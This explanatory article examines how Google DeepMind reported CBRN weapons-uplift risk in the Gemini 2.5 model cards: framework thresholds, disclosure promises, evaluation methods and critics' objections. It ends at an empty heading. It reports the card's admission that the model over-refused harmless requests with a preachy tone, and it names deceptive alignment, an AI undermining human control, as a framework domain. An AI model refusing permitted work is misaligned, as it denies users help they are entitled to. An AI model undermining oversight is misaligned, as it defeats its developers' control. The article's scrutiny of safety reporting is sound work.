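# How Google DeepMind reported chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in the Gemini 2.5 model cards

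## The Frontier Safety Framework, its thresholds and Google's promises to report

Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops the Gemini AI models, published the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024. The framework sets rules for testing the company's strongest models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, and for deciding what protections those models need. One such harm is a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack carried out with a model's help. During 2025 Google reported on that risk for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, mostly in short documents called model cards. The first card gave no results. In the next, Google stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level for weapons assistance. In August it reported that Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold, but it had not yet determined whether the model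 had reached the critical level.

To judge how much they can conclude from those statements, readers need to know what Google means by the level and the threshold, and what it had promised to publish.

### Two versions of the framework

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer names in advance the abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and commits to certain protections if the tests find them. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the rules. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced the first version on 17 May 2024 and described the risks as still beyond the models of the time.

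The framework is based on critical capability levels (CCLs), which are levels of ability at which a model without protections may pose a significant risk of severe harm. To set a level, Google's researchers trace the main ways a model could cause harm in a domain and identify the minimum ability it would need to contribute to that harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* covered four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development. Biosecurity had two levels, one for models that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats and one for models that could enable an expert, with a PhD or more, to develop new ones. Chemical, radiological and nuclear risks had no levels, but Google was already testing for them outside the framework and listed them as candidates for inclusion.

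Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 under the second version of its framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), dated 4 February 2025. (Versions 3.0 and 3.1 followed in September 2025 and April 2026.) Like the first version, Version 2.0 has four domains, but they are now CBRN, cybersecurity, machine learning R&D, and deceptive alignment, which is the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. Autonomy is no longer a separate domain. A single level, CBRN Uplift Level 1, replaced the two biological levels and brought chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons under a CCL for the first time. Version 2.0 also dropped the separate level for a model that helps a trained biologist make something new.

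### CBRN Uplift Level 1, phrase by phrase

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with a stated baseline. A model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 if it could "significantly assist" a "low-resourced actor" by helping with "dual-use scientific protocols", and if that help would bring "a substantial increase in ability" to carry out an attack with mass casualties. A footnote states the baseline and gives a self-replicating CBRN agent as an example. Almost all of this wording matters to the later documents, but several terms are vague.

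The framework doesn't define "low-resourced actor". Version 1 referred to a non-expert, which concerns training, but "low-resourced" could refer to a lack of training, money, equipment or helpers. A trained virologist without money might or might not qualify. So it's unclear whether a model that is useful only to people with laboratory experience could reach the level.

Google did not put a number on "significantly assist", though it gave figures for other levels in the same table. The cyber uplift level requires cost or resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more, and one of the machine learning levels gives a doubling of the pace of AI progress as its example. For CBRN, assessors must judge for themselves what counts as significant. Google's own safety researchers, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), discuss a similar threshold in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*: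 helping an amateur to build a bioweapon that "meaningfully" increases the ability to do severe harm. They point out that someone has to settle what "meaningfully" means and which weapons count before anyone can design tests for it. Researchers also cannot test the threshold directly by watching an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model would help that amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

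"Dual-use scientific protocols" are procedures that have both peaceful and harmful applications. To reach the level, a model's help with them must also substantially increase the ability to kill on a large scale. A model might teach microbiology very well and still leave a user unable to complete a bottleneck step, a difficult step without which an attack fails. On a natural reading, such a model stays below the level, and Google applied this reading to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

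The CBRN baseline is a person "not using generative AI systems", who still has search engines, textbooks and journals but no other chatbot. On this wording, a model can therefore meet the threshold even if a rival's model or last year's Gemini would have given the same answer. The cyber uplift level is more lenient because it measures savings against the AI technology and tooling of 2024. Google does consider other models at a later stage. It reserved the right to adjust its recommended security for a model at a CCL if that model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

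Every CCL describes what a model could do without protections, so a model that refuses every dangerous request can still have reached one. Google chose the levels to be conservative and considers it unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm.

### The alert threshold and the safety buffer

Google cannot test continuously, so a model could reach a CCL between tests, before the matching protections are in place. To get a warning before that happens, Google sets an alert threshold, which is a test result below the CCL. The gap between the two is the safety buffer.

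Under version 1, for example, Google aimed to test whenever a model's effective compute had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, quantity of data, algorithmic progress and computation. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger. Passing an early warning test is a warning sign, and the tests were meant to be ones a model would pass before it came within one testing interval of the CCL. A model that does not pass should therefore be more than one interval away. Because Google tests again after one interval, no model it builds in the meantime should reach the CCL.

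A result below the threshold is thus a claim about both the tested model and its successors until the next round of testing. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the long technical report on the model family, makes the same inference more cautiously, saying that if a model stays under the alert threshold, models are "unlikely to reach that CCL before the next regular testing". A result above the threshold means that the buffer no longer gives any assurance and the model needs closer examination, not that it has reached the CCL. In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL but that revisions over the next few months might.

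In version 2, Google DeepMind promised to test "regularly" but gave no interval, and neither version discloses the alert threshold for CBRN. Outsiders told that a model is below the threshold know it is at least one buffer away from the critical capability level (CCL), but not how long the buffer is or what kind of answers would have used it up.

### Why the inference needs roughly continuous progress

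This approach fails if capabilities can jump suddenly, because a model might score well under the threshold in March and its successor might be past the CCL in May, with no tests in between. The technical report therefore refers readers to Shah and colleagues for the underlying assumption of "approximate continuity", which is that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps. They specify that progress is smooth relative to those inputs, not to calendar time. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, capabilities could advance very fast within months while still growing smoothly relative to research effort.

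They note that large discontinuities have historically been rare in fields where many people are working hard to improve the same measure. Broad benchmarks have been fairly predictable. They cite Owen, who extrapolated aggregate scores over a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 percentage points, and Gadre and colleagues, who predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point using a twentieth of the compute. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but most recorded sudden gains are no larger than 50 points, and they found only a few cases of a model going from chance to above 90 percent. Their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task about hindsight, both involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

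This argument is reasonable for general capabilities but weaker for CBRN uplift, which depends on particular knowledge and laboratory skills. Shah and colleagues respond to worries about narrow jumps by arguing that if a model suddenly improves at one thing, its other weaknesses will probably become the bottleneck and limit the damage. That seems right for a model acting alone, but uplift involves a model and a person working together, and the person may be able to supply what the model lacks. The worrying case is a narrow jump at exactly the step where amateurs get stuck, and the broad benchmarks are least informative about that case.

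Shah and colleagues raise another difficulty. After a model has been through its safety tests and gone on sale, someone outside the company may increase its abilities by finding a better way to prompt it or connect it to tools. Version 2 partly addresses this, since Google's testers try to equip the model with the kind of additions that others are likely to build. Shah and colleagues consider it an open question how much of this effort is enough.

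For these reasons, Google does not rely on the regular schedule alone. Less predictable improvements require a larger buffer, and one that was adequate at last year's pace of progress may be too small at this year's. Under version 2, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. It also intends to evaluate any of its most powerful models that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Google ran the full suite of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro because it improved markedly on Gemini 2.0 Pro.

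### What follows when a model reaches a threshold

Under version 2, reaching the alert threshold has different consequences from reaching the CCL, and readers need this distinction to understand the August 2025 card for Deep Think.

When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, consults internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. One or more internal bodies must approve the plan. The bodies Google DeepMind names include its Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), which reviews safety evidence and makes release decisions. The plan "may involve" halting deployment or further development if adequate protections are not available. Version 1 was firmer. In it, Google wrote that if a model reached the threshold before its protections were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or adopt additional protocols,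 such as more precise tests, to ensure that no model was released at a CCL without protections.

When a model reaches the CCL itself, Google must prepare a safety case, a term from safety engineering for a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google first develops safeguards against the dangerous ability, such as refusal training, filtering, misuse detection and response procedures. It then tests how well they hold up and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that a corporate governance body must review and approve the safety case before general release. Afterwards, Google is to keep revising the case as it learns more about threats and through red teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat the safeguards.

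The requirement applies only to "general availability", which a footnote defines as public release for production use without significant restrictions on who may use the model or for what. A trial release, or one for selected users, appears to fall outside it.

The other requirement concerns theft. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can strip out most of its safeguards. For each CCL, Google recommends a security level on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. It recommends level 2 for CBRN Uplift Level 1 and level 4 for the most demanding of the machine learning levels. Google grants that a leak of a model at the CBRN level could be highly damaging, but considers actors with few resources unlikely to be able to steal one. That is plausible, but it does not address a more capable thief who takes the weights and passes them on. Google also presents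 these levels as recommendations to the whole industry, and says they have limited social value unless other developers follow them too.

### What Google had promised to publish

In version 2, Google does not promise to publish test results. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to inform the appropriate government authorities, and may share test results and plans for protections with them. It may also consider telling other outside organisations. Reaching an alert threshold does not trigger any disclosure.

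Results have reached the public in other documents, whose names are easy to confuse. A model card is Google's short account of a model's properties, limits and safety tests. A technical report is a long paper on a whole model family, which Google publishes once the family is generally available. The first Gemini technical report, *Gemini* (2023), included a passage on CBRN. Human raters assessed the models' answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the models also answered more than 360 closed questions on hazardous chemicals. Anthropic and OpenAI, Google's main competitors, issue system cards, which are longer than Google's model cards and cover both tests and protections. Journalists often treat the names as interchangeable. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, use "system card" and "model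 card" for the same thing. A complaint that a "safety report" is missing can therefore mean that Google has published nothing, or that it has published something much thinner than its competitors have.

Google made the promises that critics later held against it outside the Frontier Safety Framework. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including Google. The sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Models are in scope if they are more powerful overall than the industry frontier, which then meant systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fortune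 (2023) observed at the time that the commitments did not specify who would hold the companies to account. The text also sets no deadline, so a company could publish its report a month after releasing a model and argue that it had kept its word, although a report published that late would be of little use as a check on the release.

The second set dates from the AI Seoul Summit, which opened on 21 May 2024, four days after Google announced version 1. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including "Google / Google DeepMind". The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Google published version 2 the week before that summit.

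Two of the eight numbered commitments became important. Both are in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents. Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, and one of those stages is before deployment. They should also take account of "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for example by independent evaluators or their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they are to explain "how, if at all, external actors", including governments, academics, civil society and the general public, take part in assessing the risks of their models.

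The campaign group PauseAI accused Google of breaking these commitments in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, but its quotation of commitment I omits the words "internal and", which makes the sentence seem to cover only outside evaluations. The full text is looser. The words "as appropriate" give a company considerable discretion over whether to seek outside evaluation, and commitment I does not itself require publication. Commitment VII requires public transparency about the first six, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Commitment VIII has no such exception. Because it includes the words "if at all", a company could comply without involving outsiders, but it would have to disclose that none had taken part.

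## March and April 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro is released, and its first model card gives no CBRN results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It published the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April. The card contains no results for CBRN or any other domain of the Frontier Safety Framework.

### An "experimental" release

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced the model in a blog post titled *Gemini 2.5*. He wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard that measures which models' answers people prefer, and scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by subject specialists. That score was a record for a model working without tools. Google named the release Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental and made it available immediately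 to developers in Google AI Studio and to subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid tier of the Gemini app. The post contains nothing about safety tests.

Within days of the release, *Google breaks its promises*, published in the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, called it one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and pointed out that the word "safety" does not appear in the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build bioweapons, and the newsletter asked whether Google's model, if it was better than theirs, also increased that risk. High scores on general benchmarks don't show that it did, because those benchmarks are a poor guide to whether a model can help with weapons, but they are a good reason to want the test results. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer by the time of publication.

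Other observers disagreed about how much the missing documents mattered. In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* (state of the art), the blogger thezvi reproduced an exchange between Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project. Wildeford thought the missing documents were not concerning yet but set a bad norm for more capable models. Woodside thought they were already concerning. He argued that Anthropic had measured a 2.1-fold uplift on its biology tests and treated anything below 2.8-fold as acceptable, so if Google had a similar limit, its new model might already be over it. Google had disclosed neither its limit nor its score, and Woodside made clear that this was a hypothetical. thezvi sided with Woodside, though he attributed the omission to "operational incompetence" rather than an attempt to hide anything.

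On 29 March, Google extended access to the experimental model to all Gemini app users, including free users. The Gemini team said it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap", in a post quoted by Android Authority (2025). Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025), published on 4 April, also described the model as available to all Gemini users.

According to PauseAI's timeline, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini models, told the news site TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card yet because the company considered it an "experimental" release. A week earlier, in Google's *Listen to our podcast episode all about Gemini 2.5* (2025), she had called it the best model Google had ever built and one of the best in the industry.

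The explanation is weak. Anyone with the Gemini app could use this model, and Google didn't change it before documenting it. A delay might be reasonable for a model that few people can use, or one that the developer expects to change before the real launch. The benchmark scores in the April card come from the version of 25 March, and Google later confirmed in a footnote to the 9 May edition of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that the model it had been calling "Preview" was the Experimental model of 25 March. The White House commitments cover all significant public releases, with no exception for experimental ones. Google's better defence is that the commitments set no deadline.

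Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that a Google DeepMind spokesperson had given Fortune a different answer, describing "pre-release testing, including internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and saying that a safety report and model cards were "forthcoming". The spokesperson had first sent that statement on 2 April, and a week later there was still no card. Development evaluations track a model during and after training, and assurance evaluations check it against Google's content policies before release. There was no mention of the Frontier Safety Framework or CBRN in the statement.

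Google also did not answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. Google had given the UK institute access to earlier generations of Gemini. Nolan and Kahn thought that not answering might breach the Seoul commitment to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk, if they do.

### The card of 16 April

The model card has seven numbered pages, or eight with the cover, though Kahn and Nolan (2025) counted six in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The first four pages cover the model's design, training data, hardware and benchmark scores. Google gives the scores as percentages, alongside those of five rival models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. For example, Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 84.0% of the questions in a test of graduate-level science, compared with 79.7%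 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

The safety material takes up roughly the last two pages. Google gives five results there, each as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, an older Google model. Three concern how often the model's answers break Google's content rules in English text, in other languages, and in response to images. The other two concern the tone of its refusals and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe. All five come from automated tests. Google says it also did human red teaming but reports no findings from it.

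In text, the rate of rule-breaking changed by -3.6%. Google describes the figures as "absolute" percentage changes, which most naturally means percentage points. On that reading, the rate could have fallen from 4% of test cases with the older model to 0.4% with the new one, or from 40% to 36.4%. Readers can work out only that the older model's rate was at least 3.6%. Google writes that its assurance evaluations found "low violation rates", but it gives no number for "low".

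Google compared the new model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was two generations old, and not with its immediate predecessor, Gemini 2.0. The new model could therefore have been worse than Gemini 2.0 on every measure despite these figures.

The changes depend on the test as well as on the model. By 9 May Google had revised its questions and the automated grader and recalculated all five figures for the same model against the same baseline:

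| Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, text | -3.6% | -7.0% |
| Rule-breaking, other languages | -2.1% | -2.14% |
| Rule-breaking, images | -4.2% | -0.8% |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7% | +5.7% |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6% | +4.3% |

The improvement on text nearly doubled, and most of the improvement on images disappeared. Google warned readers not to compare the new figures directly with those in earlier cards. The warning was fair, since better tests should replace worse ones, but readers could have learned little about the model's safety from the April figures.

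Even precise absolute rates would not have measured CBRN risk. The content rules, which Google listed in the May card but not in April, cover child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and bad medical advice. Instructions for making a weapon would presumably count as dangerous content, but an average over all these rules would hardly change if the model became much more helpful on a few questions about pathogens.

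A more basic mismatch is that a rate of rule-breaking measures what a model does with its safeguards in place, while critical capability levels (CCLs) disregard safeguards. A model could refuse more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro and still know far more virology. Many of the laboratory questions that matter for uplift also have peaceful uses, so a helpful answer might not break any rule.

Google listed two main known safety limitations, "over-refusals and tone". The model sometimes declined harmless requests, and its refusals could sound "preachy". Both are faults of excessive caution, and a reader worried about weapons would want to know where the model was not cautious enough.

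The card ends with six mitigations:

- filtering the training data;
- conditional pre-training, which generally means labelling training text so that developers can steer the model later;
- supervised fine-tuning on example answers;
- reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback;
- safety policies and "desiderata", the behaviour Google wants from the model;
- product-level measures such as safety filters.

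Google calls the list incomplete. None of the six items is specific to CBRN, and the list would apply to almost any commercial chatbot of the time. Google gives no evidence of how well any of them works.

### One bullet on the framework

Google mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework once in the card, in a list of the types of evaluation it had carried out. The entry was "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations", with a link to version 2 of the framework. Google did not name the four domains, describe a test, or state whether the model had reached an alert threshold or a CCL.

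Some of the press coverage missed the model card's one bullet on the framework. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, an article for the technology site Dataconomy, reported that experts including Wildeford and Woodside were disappointed that the document didn't mention the framework. Gülen also called the model card a "technical report", which it was not. The error makes little difference for judging the model's CBRN risk, because a bullet without a result is no more informative than no mention at all. It matters more for judging Google's conduct, because in that bullet the company put on record that it had run tests under the framework, which it had not claimed in its statement to Fortune two weeks earlier.

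Google wrote at the front of the card that it would publish a technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. It would publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". A reader in April could therefore expect CBRN results at some point, but Google gave no date. Woodside noted, in Gülen's account, that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had also just announced a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a report, and a spokesperson said its report was "coming soon" too. Woodside hoped the phrase meant that Google would publish more often, including results for models it had not yet released to the public.

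### Had Google finished its tests?

Wildeford complained that the card gave so little information, so late, that no one could verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments on safety. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan reported on 17 April that he inferred from the delay and the missing results, such as those of attempts to get bioweapon instructions out of the model, that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He suspected that it still had not.

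As another explanation, Bankston suggested that Google might have finished the tests but adopted a policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users. Taken literally, this doesn't fit the dates, because Google had opened the model to all Gemini users on 29 March. It fits better if "released" means generally available, a stage that Google said the 2.5 series had not reached. The framework also requires a safety case only for general availability, so calling a release experimental or a preview could delay the safety case as well as the publication of test results.

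A Google spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had reneged on its commitments, and that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family". According to Gülen, Google also said that it carries out safety tests and "adversarial red teaming" before release, even when its reports omit the details. Neither reply answers Bankston's question. The first is about whether Google kept its promises, and Google could have done the testing described in the second without finishing its CBRN tests.

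The card gives Google some support. In it, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", and the list below that sentence includes the framework tests. Read literally, this means the framework tests were run before release, which contradicts Bankston. But the sentence would also be true if Google had run only some of those tests by then, and "release" in a card for the Preview might mean the release of the Preview rather than the launch on 25 March. In the May edition, Google removed "prior to release" from that sentence and moved the framework tests from the list into a separate sentence.

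In May, Google also gave a new argument, writing that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 would probably not reach a CCL. This argument relies on the safety buffer. Google may therefore have considered the release safe based on the older model's results and completed the tests on the new one afterwards, a possibility that Bankston had not raised. The framework would permit that for an ordinary successor. The argument is weaker for a model that Google had advertised as "a big leap over 2.0" in coding, because the buffer is reliable only if abilities do not jump sharply between models. A jump in coding need not bring a jump in biology, but only tests on the new model could show that it hadn't.

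None of these documents gives the date of any CBRN test. Bankston's inference was reasonable given what Google had published by 17 April, but it remains an inference. Google could have refuted it by publishing the test dates.

Bankston also worried that the promise of one full report per model family might mean Google would no longer publish results for fine-tuned versions, such as models specialised for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. The same concern would apply to a version that Google had made better at biology.

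Other companies also published little that month. Critics faulted Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Google could hardly make the same argument, because it had announced that its model led the field. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter in August complaining about the delay and the thin card.

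In April, Google listed a separate report on dangerous capabilities as "coming soon" on the front of the model card. By 9 May, it had removed that mention and put the results in the card instead.

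## April to June 2025: Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach the CBRN level

Google first published CBRN results for Gemini 2.5 Pro about a month after releasing the model, in an update to the April card. The CBRN section very probably first appeared in the edition of 28 April, because PauseAI dates the first mention of outside testers to that edition, and in the edition of 9 May Google mentions those testers only in the CBRN section. The May card has 17 numbered pages, ten more than the first card, and about half of the 17 concern the Frontier Safety Framework. Google made the model generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's product documentation page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, has the same date. It repeats the CBRN section almost word for word and adds a section on outside testing.

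Google concluded in both May and June that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached CBRN Uplift Level 1. The model had also not reached the alert threshold for that level, although it had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google's internal tests used multiple-choice questions, which produce scores, and open-ended questions, which experts grade. The CBRN conclusion depends almost entirely on the open-ended questions, and Google published far less about those.

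### The multiple-choice tests

Google charted the model's scores on three external benchmarks, made up of six sets of questions:

- an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work in virology;
- three parts of LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, on laboratory protocols, DNA cloning, and DNA and protein sequences;
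- the biology and chemistry parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), whose questions stand in for knowledge that would be useful to someone making a weapon.

Google describes these as a selection and does not state whether it ran other multiple-choice tests.

Google shuffled the answer choices, ran each benchmark 100 times and reported the mean share of correct answers, because a model may favour whichever option comes first and may answer the same question differently on a second try. This makes the averages stable, but it doesn't show whether better prompting could have produced higher scores.

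Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark by a statistically significant margin. Google calls the information in the questions "necessary, but not sufficient" for a malicious actor to cause severe harm. A model that can't answer them is less likely to be able to help with a weapon, but a high score doesn't show whether a model can help, because it may know the right answers and still be unable to get a user through the practical work.

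Google compared Gemini's scores only with those of other Gemini models, which shows progress but not whether the scores are high or low. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added human experts' scores from published studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them, within the margin of error, on the other three.

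The comparison with virologists is not like for like, because they had to identify every correct answer on the virology test, while Gemini had to pick only one. This difference in format can affect scores considerably. Reed and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the single-answer version. When SecureBio required every correct answer, o3 did better than o1, scoring 44% to o1's 35%. Google's virology score is therefore a poor guide to how Gemini compares with a virologist, and perhaps also to how much it had improved on its predecessors.

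Even with that allowance, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the six multiple-choice tests. Reed and colleagues suggest that scoring below expert level can serve as a natural cut-off for ruling out a risk, and the model was not clearly below that level on any of them. Support for Google's verdict therefore has to come from other evidence.

### The open-ended questions

For its second method, Google asked the model open-ended questions, each about one step of a longer path to causing harm. The scenarios varied in the type of actor, the equipment available and the harm intended. The questions ranged from those a non-expert might ask to those that mostly someone with a PhD and many years of experience could ask or answer. Experts in each field then assessed the answers for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and how easily a person could act on them.

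This is much closer to what the CCL describes than a multiple-choice test, where the right answer is already on the page and the model only has to recognise it. The model must produce the procedure itself, and an expert can spot a missing step or vague instruction that would leave an amateur stuck. Google also gave the same prompts to earlier models so that its experts could compare the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were often more detailed and more accurate. In some domains, which Google does not name, certain answers were "more technically precise and potentially actionable".

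The method still has limits, and it could overstate or understate the risk. The experts read the answers, but nobody tried to carry them out. To judge whether an amateur could act on an answer, experts have to imagine not knowing things they have known for decades. Their questions may also make the model look more dangerous than it would be for an amateur, who may not know what to ask. On the other hand, a determined amateur could spend months asking the model follow-up questions about each failed attempt, and a set of prepared prompts may miss what that would achieve.

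The open-ended questions covered biology, radiological materials and nuclear weapons, but not chemistry. Google's only internal evidence on chemical weapons therefore came from multiple-choice questions, mainly the chemistry part of WMDP, and Google itself said that a good score on such questions is inconclusive. Google noted that its outside testers did cover chemistry. But the outside tests it later described used the version of the model released on 6 May, and Google had probably published its conclusion on 28 April. Unless those testers had early access to that version or had also examined an earlier one, Google had little evidence for its first conclusion about chemical risk.

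### From better answers to "CCL not reached"

Google acknowledged that the model's accurate and detailed answers could lower barriers for low-resourced actors at several stages of certain attacks. It also acknowledged that the model gathers scattered procedures into one place and fills in gaps, which gives a user "incremental uplift" over searching open sources. But Google found that the model does not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", and concluded that the model does not cross the CCL.

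An example with invented numbers shows that the idea behind the last point is sound. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, all necessary, and an amateur has a 50% chance of completing each of four but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth, the bottleneck. The chance of completing all five is about 1 in 1,600. If a model raises the chance for each of the four easier steps to 80% but doesn't help with the bottleneck, the overall chance is still only about 1 in 244. It can't exceed 1 in 100 while the chance of completing the fifth step stays at 1%.

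A weakness of this argument is that the chance of success in that example grew more than sixfold without any help at the bottleneck. The CCL refers to "a substantial increase in ability", but Google doesn't specify whether ability must rise a lot from the amateur's starting point or reach some absolute level that matters. If the model instead gave no help with the easy steps but raised the chance at the bottleneck from 1% to 10%, the overall chance would grow tenfold, to 1 in 160. Yet nobody would call a model consistent if it got people past a step one time in ten.

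"Consistently or completely" is a demanding standard, and neither word appears in the definition of the CCL. A model could fall short of it by being useless at every bottleneck, but also by getting users all the way past a bottleneck only sometimes, or most of the way past every time. The difference matters because unreliable help may be very useful to someone who can test the answers and try again, even if it does little for an amateur who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

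Google's wording varies on a related point. In its summary and main argument, it writes that the model does not enable progress through "key bottleneck stages". In reporting the results of the open-ended questions, it instead writes "all key bottleneck steps". Under the second wording, the model might have taken users completely past some bottlenecks, but not all of them. Google may well have meant the same thing each time, but readers have only these phrases to judge by.

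Google adds that anyone who prompted Gemini 2.0 well could already get many of the concepts and answers from it. This affects how much harm releasing the new model could add, but not whether the model reaches the CCL, whose baseline is a person without generative AI. If Gemini 2.0 could already supply much of the same help, it was closer to the CCL than its benchmark score would suggest.

Google also says the model was below the alert threshold, and it describes its alert thresholds as "significantly below" the CCLs. The bottleneck argument addresses only the CCL. Google gives no separate reason to believe that a model with potentially actionable answers, which could lower barriers at several stages, was still well below the CCL. Yet its assurance about later models depends on the alert threshold.

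### What readers cannot check

A reader who wanted to check the verdict would need several things that Google left out of the CBRN section:

- the value of the alert threshold, or even whether it is a score, a grade or a judgement;
- the scale on which the experts graded answers, and the grades they gave;
- the number of open-ended questions, and the number of experts;
- how often the experts agreed with one another;
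- which steps counted as key bottlenecks, and how far the model got with each;
- the multiple-choice scores as figures in the text, since they appear only in a bar chart;
- whether the testers used a version of the model without its training to refuse dangerous requests.

The last item matters because CCLs don't take safeguards into account. If the experts tested a model trained to refuse or answer vaguely, they may have mistaken that behavior for a lack of ability. Google may have controlled for this, but it doesn't say whether it did.

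Keeping some of these items secret is reasonable. A list of the steps at which the model fails would tell a weapon-maker where to look for help elsewhere, and a list of the steps at which it succeeds would be worse. Publishing the number of questions or experts carries no such risk. Google was also more open about machine learning research. *Gemini 2.5* discloses that the alert threshold in that domain is a specific average score on a named benchmark, set above human performance because the tasks suit AI systems, but it includes no equivalent statement for CBRN.

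Reed and colleagues measured the omissions against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. One of them had led the work on STREAM, and two others had helped to write it. The team assessed the final edition of the card, which Google updated on 27 June, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list. The card met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria on any benchmark, even counting those it met only partly. Google did better than its rivals on one point by giving labelled confidence intervals for the virology test.

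The checklist came out after the card, so Google could not have followed it, and Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people might score some items differently. It also covers only benchmarks, not the open-ended questions, which are the most important part of the evidence.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave a more favourable assessment. Its survey of seven developers' reports, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), rated the detail in Google's CBRN section as moderate. It also credited the section with human baselines, but this looks like a mistake, since Google's chart contains only Gemini models.

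### The May version inherits the March result

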